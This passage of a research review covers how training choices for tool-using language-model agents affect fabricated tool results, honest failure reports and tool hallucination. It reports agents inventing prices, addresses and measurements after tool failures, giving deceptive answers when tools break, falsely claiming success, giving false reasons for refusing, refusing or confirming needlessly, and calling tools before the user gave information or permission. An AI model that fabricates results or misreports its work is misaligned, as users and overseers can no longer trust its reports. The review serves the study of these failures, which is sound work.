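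Guo and colleagues call this a reduction in hallucination, which fits the usual sense of tool hallucination, but a needless call differs from a fabricated observation because the model still waits for a real reply. The model also learned to predict only the benchmark's message that a call had passed or failed, which is much simpler than tool output. Reinforcement learning, which included no prediction loss, then nearly removed the difference between the two models, and they scored 89.8% and 90.0% on the same kind of request.

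Their system then uses invented outcomes deliberately. The model writes several possible calls, predicts the result of each, and submits the one it predicts is most likely to pass. Its predictions of whether a call would pass were correct in 93.6% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. The program uses these predictions only to choose a call and never presents them as real results. A model can therefore write predicted results on request without deceiving anyone, as long as the program keeps them separate from what the tools return.

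### The missing count of fabricated observations

No published study of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning appears to have trained the same model with and without loss on tool output and then counted the tool results each version made up in free generation.

Two 2026 studies don't fill this gap, although their wording suggests they do. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) compares "masked" with "full" training, but the mask covers the model's reasoning, and both versions leave tool output out of the loss. The paper's "hallucinated tool rate" counts calls to tools that don't exist. In the 9B models, this rate was below 0.1% with and without the mask, even though the share of tasks in which the model gave any final answer was 86.0% with the mask and 17.5% without it.

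In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) test "observation masking", which removes the agent's own inspection commands from the loss, such as those that list a folder or print a file. This lowered a 32B model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.6% to 13.8%. In a second test with equal numbers of masked turns, masking inspections of files that the agent later used lowered the score by 3.4 points, while masking random turns lowered it by 1.5. Inspecting files could plausibly prevent fabrication, since an agent that doesn't look at a file has to guess what is in it, but Yang, Tao and colleagues did not measure such guesses.

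Task scores can't replace the missing count of invented terminal output. In Zhang and colleagues' tests after GRPO, each 8B model made 1,424 attempts and failed about 1,250 of them. The scores could be identical even if one model had invented terminal output in 10% of its failed attempts and the other in none. As with ECHO, successful attempts can also contain invented results. But an agent that regularly wrote its own terminal output instead of running commands could hardly have matched the masked model's scores.

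Other measurements confirm that more capable models do not always fabricate less. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* looked for fabricated tool use in runs that ended with a wrong answer and found none for GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but the rate for Gemini-2.0-Flash was 38.5%. These figures come from the setup described earlier, which had no stop string.

Prediction error is no better as a substitute, because it measures a different probability. Let $s$ be the chance that a model stops after a call, and $q$ the chance that it writes a tool result if it does not stop. The chance of a false tool reply is then

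$$P(\text{false reply}) = (1 - s)\,q$$

Teacher-forced prediction of an observation begins after the model has stopped and the real output has arrived, so it measures neither $s$ nor $q$. Suppose one model predicts the lamp's observation very well and stops with probability 0.9999, while another predicts it badly and stops with probability 0.99. If $q$ is 0.5 for both, the better predictor writes a false reply after one call in 20,000 and the worse one after one call in 200. Swapping the stopping probabilities would reverse these rates without changing either model's prediction error.

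The formula also leaves out results that the model asserts in its answer after stopping properly, which prediction error doesn't measure either.

It would be fairly easy to count how often Zhang and colleagues' models invent tool output. Every observation in the training data opens with "New Terminal Output:", so a researcher could search the models' own turns for that phrase. If one model invented output after 1% of calls and the other after 2%, about 2,300 independent calls per model would usually be enough to detect the difference. The existing evaluations contain tens of thousands of turns per model, although turns from the same run are not independent.

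Old logs would not show any false reply that the program had cut off at the turn-end token, so the researcher would also have to let generation continue past that token. To detect invented results in final answers, the researcher would need another test in which some calls fail or return nothing, and would compare each answer with what the tools returned.

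## Training on failed tool calls and honest reports of failure

Testing whether an agent invents answers requires tool calls that fail, but many training sets contain none. Ouajdi and colleagues, for example, build their transcripts by running a chain of tool calls, keeping it only if it executes successfully, and then having a language model write a user request to match. This avoids requests that no available tool can serve, but it produces no examples of what to do after an error.

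Other developers keep transcripts whose final answer is correct, even if they contain errors along the way. This filter can remove the most honest examples. Suppose a teacher model hits 100 timeouts that it can't work around. It reports the failure in 90 cases and guesses in the other 10, and two of the guesses happen to be right. The filter removes all 90 honest reports and the eight wrong guesses, and keeps the two correct guesses.

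### Four ways to use a timed-out call

Suppose that lookup_price(4417) in the lamp transcript returns "error: request timed out". The agent calls the tool again, receives the price and answers. A developer could use this run in four ways:

| Option | Loss on the first call | Loss on the text after the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the transcript | no | no |
| Train on the whole run | yes | yes, on the second call and the answer |
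| Mask the failed call | no | yes, on the second call and the answer |
| Replace the ending with an honest failure report | yes | yes, on the report |

An honest failure report might read, "The price lookup timed out, so I don't know what lamp 4417 costs." Training on the whole run teaches recovery, but if the first call was malformed, it also teaches the model to write malformed calls. Masking the failed call from the loss avoids this, and the model still sees the call and the error message in its context.

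When a tool call times out, the call itself was correct, but software that finds failed calls by looking for error messages would still mask it. Masking a whole turn also removes its turn-end token from the loss. Both effects are probably small when the data contain many successful calls.

Studies of failed calls also measure different outcomes. Some measure recovery, where the agent still gets the value it needed, and others measure abstention, where it declines to answer, whether or not it had to. Neither measures how often an agent invents a value. Suppose two agents each face 100 failed calls. The first recovers from 50, reports 45 honestly and invents a value in 5. The second recovers from 60, reports 10 honestly and invents a value in 30. A benchmark that counts correct answers would rank the second agent higher, although it invents values six times as often.

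### Masking failed calls

In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) found tool-calling errors in 17% of 12,247 transcripts that GPT-4 had written for an earlier model. They proposed leaving such calls out of the loss and tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained on 1,217 transcripts from GPT-4o. On 382 requests that could take several calls, the share that got a valid answer within nine turns rose from 59.3% to 68.9%. The combined rate of tool-call errors fell from 9.8% to 6.8%.

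The results on single calls were mixed. The model chose the right tool and parameters in 64.9% of cases with the mask and 70.2% without it on one test set, but did slightly better with the mask on another. Ye and colleagues point out that single-call tasks give the model little chance to repeat the errors in the transcripts. Errors such as calling a nonexistent tool or leaving out a parameter rose from 0.7% to 1.2% in the longer tasks, though these rates are too low to show much. The study did not measure whether the model made up results after a failed call.

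In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of masking errors from the effect of including them. Their agents analyse satellite data by writing Python code that calls specialized tools. For each of 12 training tasks, they collected 100 transcripts in which a larger model reached the right answer, often after several errors. They masked every turn that caused an error message or broke a task rule. For comparison, they trained models on 1,200 error-free transcripts whose code they had checked by hand. The table shows how many of 176 new tasks each model solved and what share of its actions caused errors.

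| Training data | 4B: tasks solved | 4B: actions with errors | 8B: tasks solved | 8B: actions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56 | 45.8% | 34 | 53.1% |
| Error-free transcripts | 59 | 57.4% | 62 | 57.8% |
| Errors and recoveries, unmasked | 66 | 36.9% | 79 | 23.7% |
| Errors and recoveries, failed turns masked | 73 | 31.6% | 82 | 18.0% |

After training on the error-free transcripts, the models made more errors than before. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these models had never seen how to recover, so one error often led to another. The hand-checked transcripts were probably also less varied, which could account for some of the difference. Adding errors and recoveries to the transcripts lowered the error rate by 20 points or more in both models. The mask lowered it by a further 5 to 6 points, but its gains of seven and three solved tasks are within the margin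 of error. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the failed calls in the transcripts.

Before its successful attempts, the larger model received hints based on its earlier failures and the reference solution. These hints raised its success rate from 23.5% to 69.3%, but Ouyang and colleagues removed them from the training data. Some of the choices in the transcripts may therefore have had no basis visible to the trained models, the same problem that hidden information causes in distillation.

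In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule for models that answer questions about images by cropping them. If a training transcript contains two tool calls, they treat the first as unhelpful and compute the loss only on the response after it. Without this rule, they argue, the model would learn to make a wrong call deliberately and then correct it. The rule can also mask useful calls, since a first crop may be correct but insufficient. Wang and colleagues consider the mask essential for a stable start to training, but their ablations remove only other components of the method.

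Ouyang and colleagues apply a similar idea in reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, a successful run with one bad call makes the bad call more probable too. To prevent this, they set the advantage to zero for failed turns in successful runs with a positive advantage. If a successful run has a negative advantage because it took too many steps, they set the advantage to zero for the turns after the last error. This raised the number of solved tasks from 111 to 116 and lowered the error rate from 7.7% to 6.1%. Ordinary GRPO had already reduced the error rate from 31.6% to 10.3%, so the model learned to avoid most errors using only the outcome reward.

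### Simulated errors and practice at recovery

A developer without enough natural failures can add artificial ones. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, generate conversations in which a language model simulates the tools. To create a tool error, they compare a model's attempted call with the correct one. If the two differ, they prompt a model for a hint about the difference and use the hint as the error message. In one example, an agent logs a calorie intake of zero, and the tool returns a message that the count should reflect actual intake. The agent then enters 2,120. The researchers also simulate user errors, such as a request that leaves out the down payment on a car, so that the agent has to ask for it.

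Removing both kinds of error from 2,000 training examples lowered the score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, from 28.5% to 23.8%. The score fell by 6 points on basic tasks and 9 on tasks with long contexts, but by only 1 point on tasks with a missing function and 3 on tasks with a missing parameter. The small drops on these last two are surprising because the simulated user errors give the model practice at noticing such gaps. The simulated errors seem to have helped more with completing tasks than with recognizing when to hold back.

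Crouse and colleagues assume that the purpose of an error message is to point the agent to the right call, so every simulated tool error contains a hint and is followed by the correct call. A real timeout contains no such hint, and sometimes no call will work. A model trained only on solvable errors gets no practice at stopping and reporting that it has no result.

In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model try out the tools before starting on the task and correct its mistakes along the way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its transcripts for 1,500 requests and measured the share of test requests that a judge model considered solved:

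| Training data | Requests solved |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 59.7% |
| No self-correction | 56.2% |
| No initial trials | 55.4% |
| No filter for solved requests | 56.4% |

Self-correction mattered most on the hardest requests, where leaving it out lowered the score from 57.4% to 50.8%, a difference of only four of the test's 61 requests. The last row suggests that filtering for success improves task performance. But Gao and colleagues compared the filtered data with a set that also included failed transcripts of every kind. They did not test adding only the failures that the teacher had reported honestly.

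Failed calls in the context can also cause harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that agents are less likely to succeed when their history contains failed calls. It adds a second advantage to GRPO, based on the share of a run's tool calls that were valid and executable:

$$R^{\text{tool}} = \frac{\text{number of valid calls}}{\text{number of calls}}$$

A run without calls scores zero, so an agent can't improve its score by avoiding tools. If a timeout counts as a failed call, the lamp run with one timeout and one successful lookup scores 0.5. An agent that made one call and honestly reported the timeout would score zero, the same as an agent that invented the price without calling the tool. The signal usefully rewards successful calls, but developers would need another reward for honesty.

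Wang and colleagues show why the score for a run without calls matters. When they rewarded useful tool calls only in runs with correct answers, up to 18% of the calls failed to execute. The model then almost stopped calling the tool, answering directly instead. When they rewarded useful calls whether or not the answer was correct, the failure rate stayed low and the model kept calling the tool about once per question.

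### How outcome rewards affect honest reports

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward an agent for reporting a failure. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, a correct answer earns 10 points minus small penalties for extra turns and errors. A run without a correct answer starts at −1 and can earn up to 1.45 points for progress, whatever the agent writes at the end. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns about one point more, on average, than an honest failure report.

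GRPO can even make honest reports less likely, because the negative advantage of a failed run also applies to a truthful admission of failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using an arithmetic game where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples that included admissions of failure, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions.

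Over 20 repetitions of the reinforcement learning, the share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share admitted fell only slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, with ten runs above the starting value and ten below. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the software divided each batch, which changes rounding in the computation, the share admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

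In all 517 groups examined that contained both successes and failures, the training signal discouraged admitting failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admissions from this signal raised their frequency by 19 points on average. Larger tests did not show that shielding reliably made repeated runs more alike. A more successful method penalized the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed but well-formed responses. This made admission rates much more consistent, though the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems.

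Honest reports learned in fine-tuning may therefore survive later reinforcement learning in one run and mostly disappear in the next. Developers have to measure honest reporting again after the final training stage, because a stable task score is weak evidence of whether it survived. The study's main tasks didn't use tools, however, so a model that falsely claimed to have reached the target was misrepresenting its own work rather than inventing a tool result. The 1.5-billion-parameter models made such false claims after 9% to 28% of failures, and a 7-billion-parameter version made them after 2% to 59%.

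Tool errors may be easier to handle because the context often contains an explicit error message. Feng and colleagues found that a fixed phrase, "Thanks for the question", appeared in 0% to 90% of responses when nothing in the prompt determined its use. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. An error message could serve as a similar marker for an honest failure report. But telling the arithmetic models that a checker had rejected their answer did not make their admissions more consistent, so the models probably need training that links the error message to the report.

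### Rewarding honest reports directly

A reward for honest reports has to be large enough to discourage guessing without encouraging the model to give up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an honest failure report $r$. If the tool has failed and a guess would be right with probability $p$, reporting the failure earns more on average when

$$r > p$$

With an outcome-only reward, the reward $r$ for reporting failure is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. But if the model could solve a hard task with probability $q$ and would not be able to tell whether it had succeeded, it earns more on average by claiming failure at the start whenever $r > q$. Setting $r = 0.3$ would discourage guesses that are right 5% of the time, but also real attempts that succeed 20% of the time. Clear error messages reduce this conflict because the agent can attempt the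 task, see that the call failed, and still earn $r$ by reporting it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a way to avoid the problem by using tasks known to be impossible. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI switched off tools like the web browser or made them return error codes. It also removed content that the question depended on, such as an image. Earlier models had invented information when their tools were unreliable.

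Giving full reward for admitting failure on an impossible task can't discourage a successful attempt, because none is possible. However, a model that always claimed failure would also earn full reward on these tasks, so training needs enough tasks with working tools to make that a bad strategy.

OpenAI compared the new model with o3, its previous reasoning model, and counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

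| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Questions without a valid answer: correctly abstained | 44% | 53% |

The test with broken browsing tools comes closest to measuring fabricated observations after a failed call. Deception fell from 61% to 11% in that test, and it also became less common with 10 of the 11 kinds of coding obstacle. But the two models differ in many ways besides this training, and OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking to browse more effectively and make fewer factual errors. To isolate the effect of the honesty reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it.

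OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 successor, for the same kinds of deceptive behaviour on prompts representative of real use, according to the model's card. It also tested for two behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmations. Testing for that behaviour could also reveal some excessive caution, although asking for confirmation isn't the same as refusing a task.

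Of the training studies discussed here, only OpenAI's measured anything close to invented tool results:

| Study | Task success or recovery | Admitting failure or abstaining | Invented tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | valid answers, call errors | not measured | not measured |
| Ouyang and colleagues | correct answers, call errors | not measured | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | correct answers, useful crops | not measured | not measured |
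| Crouse and colleagues | completed tasks | partly, when a function or parameter is missing | not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | solved requests | not measured | not measured |
| Feng and colleagues | correct solutions | admitted failures | false success claims, without tools |
| OpenAI | not in these tests | abstention on unanswerable questions | deceptive answers with broken tools |

### Unfamiliar failures and needless refusals

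OpenAI's results give limited evidence that honesty carries over to new kinds of failure. The tests with coding obstacles, broken browsing tools and missing images closely resemble the training tasks. The questions without a valid answer come from AbstentionBench, an academic benchmark that also includes false premises and ill-posed questions. The share of questions the model answered when it should have abstained fell from 56% to 47%, or by about one-sixth, while deceptive answers with broken browsing tools fell by more than four-fifths. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the improvement was specific to situations like those in training.

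*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes correct recovery, honest failure and fabrication, and finds that agents fabricate more often when a tool returns partial data than when it denies a request outright. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's response clearly signals it. Training on disabled tools and error codes therefore covers the failures that models already handle best. To reduce fabrication further, developers would probably need examples with truncated tables, empty fields and other failures without an error message.

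Such examples require a reliable way to decide what an honest answer may contain. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark for reports after tool failures, fixes the failed tool output in advance. For each task, it also records what evidence would justify claiming success, which recovery steps are possible and what partial help the agent can safely give. A developer could use the same information to write or grade training examples. In the lamp example, the agent could say the lamp costs 38.50 euros only if a tool result showed that price, but it could offer to try again without such a result.

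OpenAI's four tests can't show whether the training caused needless refusals, because a model that claimed failure on every task would get a perfect score on all of them. Researchers could check for this by running each broken-tool task again with the tool working. If the agent reports failure only when the tool is broken, it has learned to read the tool's output rather than just to refuse. A third version in which the tool times out once and then works would show whether the agent still retries. Guo and colleagues did a similar check by testing their function-calling model on both impossible and ordinary requests.

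Researchers should also compare any such training with a simple change to the prompt. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* added one sentence that gave agents an explicit way to mark a failure, which cut dishonest answers about tenfold. The same sentence also worked in three other agent frameworks. Developers who control the prompt may therefore get much of the benefit without retraining the model.

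## Preference training against tool hallucination

Preference training can mark an invented tool result as wrong, because each example pairs a response to imitate with one to avoid. Fine-tuning on honest failure reports only shows a model what to write when a tool fails. So far, researchers have used preference training mainly against tool hallucination, which in most papers means a wrong, invented or unsupported tool call. It clearly reduces such calls in tests that resemble the training data. Researchers know much less about whether it stops models from inventing tool results.

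### How DPO uses a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a context $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a change. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more than the frozen copy does.

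Suppose a user asks what "the lamp" costs without giving its number. The preferred response is to ask which lamp the user means, and the rejected one is to call lookup_price(1234) with an invented number. If the frozen copy gives these responses probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every pair. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.58.

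The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so values of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same loss. They would also leave 96% of the probability for other responses, which could include an invented price. DPO can therefore reduce the probability of one bad response while the good response remains unlikely.

The rejected response can also contain an invented tool reply, which training then makes less probable. Developers have to make sure their software doesn't treat the invented reply as real tool output and mask it.

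### Relign and its added actions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, applied DPO to tool calls in a method called Relign. They distinguish four types of tool hallucination:

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | calls an unrelated or nonexistent tool | a weather tool for the lamp's price |
| Timing | repeats a call with the same input and output | a second lookup after the price has arrived |
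| Format | breaks the required structure | a lookup without an item number |
| Content | invents the value of a parameter | lookup_price(1234) when the user gave no number |

The timing rule could also penalize a reasonable retry. If an agent repeats a lookup after a timeout and the lookup times out again, the second call has the same input and output as the first.

Xu and colleagues argue that a model hallucinates calls partly because it has no alternative when no good call exists. Relign therefore adds two actions. The model can use ChangeTools to signal that the available tools don't fit the task, or TalkToUser to ask the user for missing information. Relign ranks correct calls above these "indecisive" actions, and ranks the indecisive actions above hallucinated calls.

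The training data came from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks built around real online services. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 examples and left 4,000 unchanged. In 3,000 they replaced the tools, which made ChangeTools the correct response. In the other 3,000 they removed a needed parameter, which made TalkToUser the correct response. They fine-tuned models on these examples, then had the models attempt the same tasks and sampled ten responses in each round. GPT-4o sorted the responses into correct calls, indecisive actions and hallucinated calls, which gave 14,000 to 19,000 preference pairs per model.

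In the lamp example, the preferred response would ask which lamp the user means, and the rejected response would call lookup_price(1234). If the user had given the number 4417, the correct lookup would be preferred over the question. Pairs like the second discourage the model from asking every time.

Xu and colleagues tested the models on RelyToolBench, which has 348 solvable tasks, 262 tasks with a missing parameter and 348 tasks with unsuitable tools. The table gives the average share of tool calls that were hallucinated.

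| Model | Before | SFT only | DPO only | Relign (SFT, then DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 23.4% | 46.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 17.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO lowered the hallucination rate by another 8 to 11 points, but DPO alone did little for Llama and Qwen. A model that wasn't fine-tuned on examples of ChangeTools or TalkToUser probably rarely writes them, so sampling yields few pairs in which the preferred response uses them.

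Task success did not visibly fall with Relign. The overall pass rate rose from 75.4% to 76.9% for ToolLLaMA, from 82.6% to 87.7% for Llama and from 83.7% to 86.9% for Qwen. Nearly two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks are unsolvable, so the overall rate could rise even if the models did worse on the solvable ones, but Xu and colleagues report gains there too. However, the test conditions favoured the method, because they altered the training and test tasks in similar ways and used GPT-4o both to sort the training pairs and to judge the test.

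When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 5,000 unaltered ToolBench examples instead of 1,000, it completed more tasks but hallucinated as often or slightly more often. They suggest this is because the data contain too few tasks that can't be completed. Filtering for successful runs creates the same gap.

### What the tool hallucination rate leaves out

Relign penalizes bad calls, and its main measure counts only calls. For a task with $N$ tool calls, of which $N_h$ are hallucinated, the rate is

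$$H = \begin{cases} N_h / N & \text{if } N > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } N = 0 \end{cases}$$

An agent that replies "The lamp costs 41 euros" without calling any tool therefore has a rate of zero, as does an agent that asks which lamp the user means. This matters in practice because Relign lowered ToolLLaMA's average from 3.7 calls per task to 0.9, so some tasks must have had no calls.

Xu and colleagues also report a "reliable pass rate", which excludes successes that depended on a hallucinated call. For Llama, it rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. But this correction also covers only hallucinated calls, so it misses answers invented without one and answers that misreport the result of a correct call.

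A later test of Relign also left out invented tool results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Relign to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, then changed the tools. They measured wrong tool choices and, where they had renamed the parameters, wrong parameters.

| Test | Llama before | Llama with Relign | Qwen before | Qwen with Relign |
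|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 22.7% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Correct tool replaced by an equivalent with another name | 50.4% | 55.2% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| Average over six versions | 41.4% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 39.4% |

To find the cause, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and recorded which tool each model named most often across ten attempts. Relign made these default choices more consistent, which suggests that the models had learned to favour particular tools instead of choosing based on the list. RoTTuning, a method that trains on altered tools, lowered the average by more than 5 points, but it made errors more common with rewritten descriptions and with misleading extra tools, which its training had not covered. Because every list in these tests contained a correct tool, the tests don't show whether Relign still helps a model avoid calling a tool when none fits.

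A model that learns to ask for a missing item number might also become less likely to invent a price, since the context contains neither value. But if Relign's gains can disappear when a tool gets a new name, they may well not extend from tool calls to tool results.

A developer could instead apply Relign's ranking directly to tool failures. After the lookup times out, a retry or an honest failure report would rank above "The lamp costs 41 euros". When the lookup works, the correct price would rank above a false report of failure. Prompting results also give some support for offering the model an alternative action. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that the sentence letting agents mark a failure cut the share of dishonest responses tenfold, while an instruction that only told them to check the tool's output cut it from 14.1% to 6.5%. It suggests the failure marker as a training target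 but does not train a model on it.

These preference pairs would also have to include refusals that give a false reason as rejected answers. For example, an agent whose price lookup timed out might reply that it isn't allowed to see prices. The agent hasn't made up a price, but it has misreported what the tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* counts such answers as dishonest, but training on data that labels every refusal as honest would reward them.

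### Reasoning training and tool hallucination

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used invented tool output in rejected responses. Their paper, *The Reasoning Trap*, examines whether training models to reason makes tool hallucination more common. They built a test called SimpleToolHalluBench from 296 tools. In half of the test, the user asks the model to use a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the other half, the model has only one, irrelevant tool. The requested tool is always missing, so the model should always say that it can't comply.

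The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require tools. The table shows how often each version hallucinated and its average reward on held-out tool tasks.

| Model | No tool available | Irrelevant tool only | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
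| The same model with a prompt against missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same model after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the increase comes from the reasoning step rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But without written reasoning, the model also learned much less about using tools. The increase in the no-tool test was more than eight times as large with reasoning, though only about twice as large per unit of reward gained. This still supports their conclusion, but less strongly than the raw rates do.

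Tool hallucination also rose during GRPO on school mathematics problems without any tools. Every task in both kinds of training had an answer, so the model was never rewarded for saying that it couldn't answer. This could explain part of the rise, much as an outcome-only reward discourages honest failure reports.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in models that others had trained. A version of Qwen2.5-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 74.3% of the no-tool requests, compared with 34.8% for the instruction-tuned version. These two models may differ in more than their reasoning, so Qwen3 gives a cleaner comparison because users can turn its reasoning on and off. With an irrelevant tool, reasoning raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8B model and from 46.6% to 50.7% for the 32B model. In the no-tool test, both models' rates also rose but stayed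 below 9%. The 8B model's increase with an irrelevant tool is clear, but the other three increases are small for 296 requests.

For DPO, Yin and colleagues built two kinds of preference pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it correctly and the rejected one refused needlessly. DPO undid about 62% of the increase in hallucination from GRPO, so the model still hallucinated more than the original. It also lost about 48% of the gain in reward from GRPO and did worse at tool tasks than before DPO.

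Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental and unavoidable. One DPO experiment on one 7B model can't establish that, and Relign reduced hallucinated calls while pass rates rose. But Relign started from models that had just learned two alternative actions, whereas DPO in *The Reasoning Trap* had to reverse a behavior that reinforcement learning had made almost universal.

Yin and colleagues' prompt told the model not to use tools that it had not been given, and had almost no effect. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, by contrast, one instruction had a large effect. This may be because Yin and colleagues' prompt prohibited something without giving the model an alternative, but the models and tasks also differed.

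SimpleToolHalluBench counts invented results and invented calls together as hallucinations. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used a restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In another, the GRPO model wrote code for a bank transfer that no tool could carry out, but reported no result. The improvement from DPO could therefore come from fewer invented calls, fewer invented results, or both.

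Fake tool calls and invented results can occur at very different rates. *AgentAM* (2026), a paper on an agent for metal 3D printing, reports them separately for a baseline that called no real tools. The model wrote a fake tool call as text in 80.4% of runs. In 62.9% of runs it stopped after the call, and in 17.5% it also invented a result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval. Only about one in five runs with a fake call also had an invented result, so a combined rate would be a poor measure of how often the model invents results.

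### Training without suppressive feedback

A mask gives a token no training signal, whereas DPO can push the probability of a bad response down. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, tested what happens without any downward push. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model produces its own runs and a teacher model scores every token the student wrote:

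$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Training makes a token more probable if its score is positive and less probable if its score is negative. If the student writes a tool name that it gives a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.01, the score is −3.4. Tool output and user replies have no loss in any of these experiments.

Kong and colleagues trained the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, on household chores in ALFWorld and tested it on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. In one variant, they replaced every negative score with zero. After 20 updates, the student completed 80% of the household tasks, so it had learned from the positive scores. But its success rate in customer service fell from 41.5% before training to 3.6%, compared with 11.5% after ordinary distillation.

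The student had started to call tools that were not on the list. In the customer-service test, it did so in 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls, spread across 726 of 800 runs. Some of these calls used generic names such as "call_tool" and "action". The household tool has a parameter named "action", so the student may have carried that name over.

Setting a negative score to zero has the same direct effect as masking the token, so the teacher's negative score for a tool name no longer affects training. Positive scores can still suppress a bad name indirectly by making a better one more probable. But the household tasks contained no customer-service tools, so training could not make their names more probable in this way.

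Removing the negative scores also weakened the feedback. When Kong and colleagues measured feedback strength on a fixed set of runs, the positive scores made up only 11.5% of the total. Weaker feedback alone would more likely leave a model close to where it started than make it invent almost nine in ten of its tool names. But the optimizer rescales updates, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of weaker feedback from the effect of removing negative scores.

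Not all suppressive feedback is useful, either. Kong and colleagues got better results when they removed feedback from only the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen most when the teacher was trained on household tasks. After 20 updates, customer-service success was 29.9%, compared with 11.5% with all feedback. The removed feedback had made up about 41% of the total by strength, and almost all of it was negative. The student seems to have needed some correction but been harmed by corrections that were too specific to household tasks.

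Ordinary distillation also produced a failure close to fabrication, even with tool output masked from the loss. In 55.8% of customer-service runs, a student trained for longer made a tool call that depended on information or permission the user had not yet given. In one run, it asked for a user ID and, in the same turn, looked up "sara_doe_496", an example from the tool's documentation.

Kong and colleagues counted invented tool names and premature calls, so their results are only indirect evidence about invented tool replies. The results are still relevant to masked fine-tuning, which also never penalizes an invented tool reply.

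### Rewards that target unsupported claims

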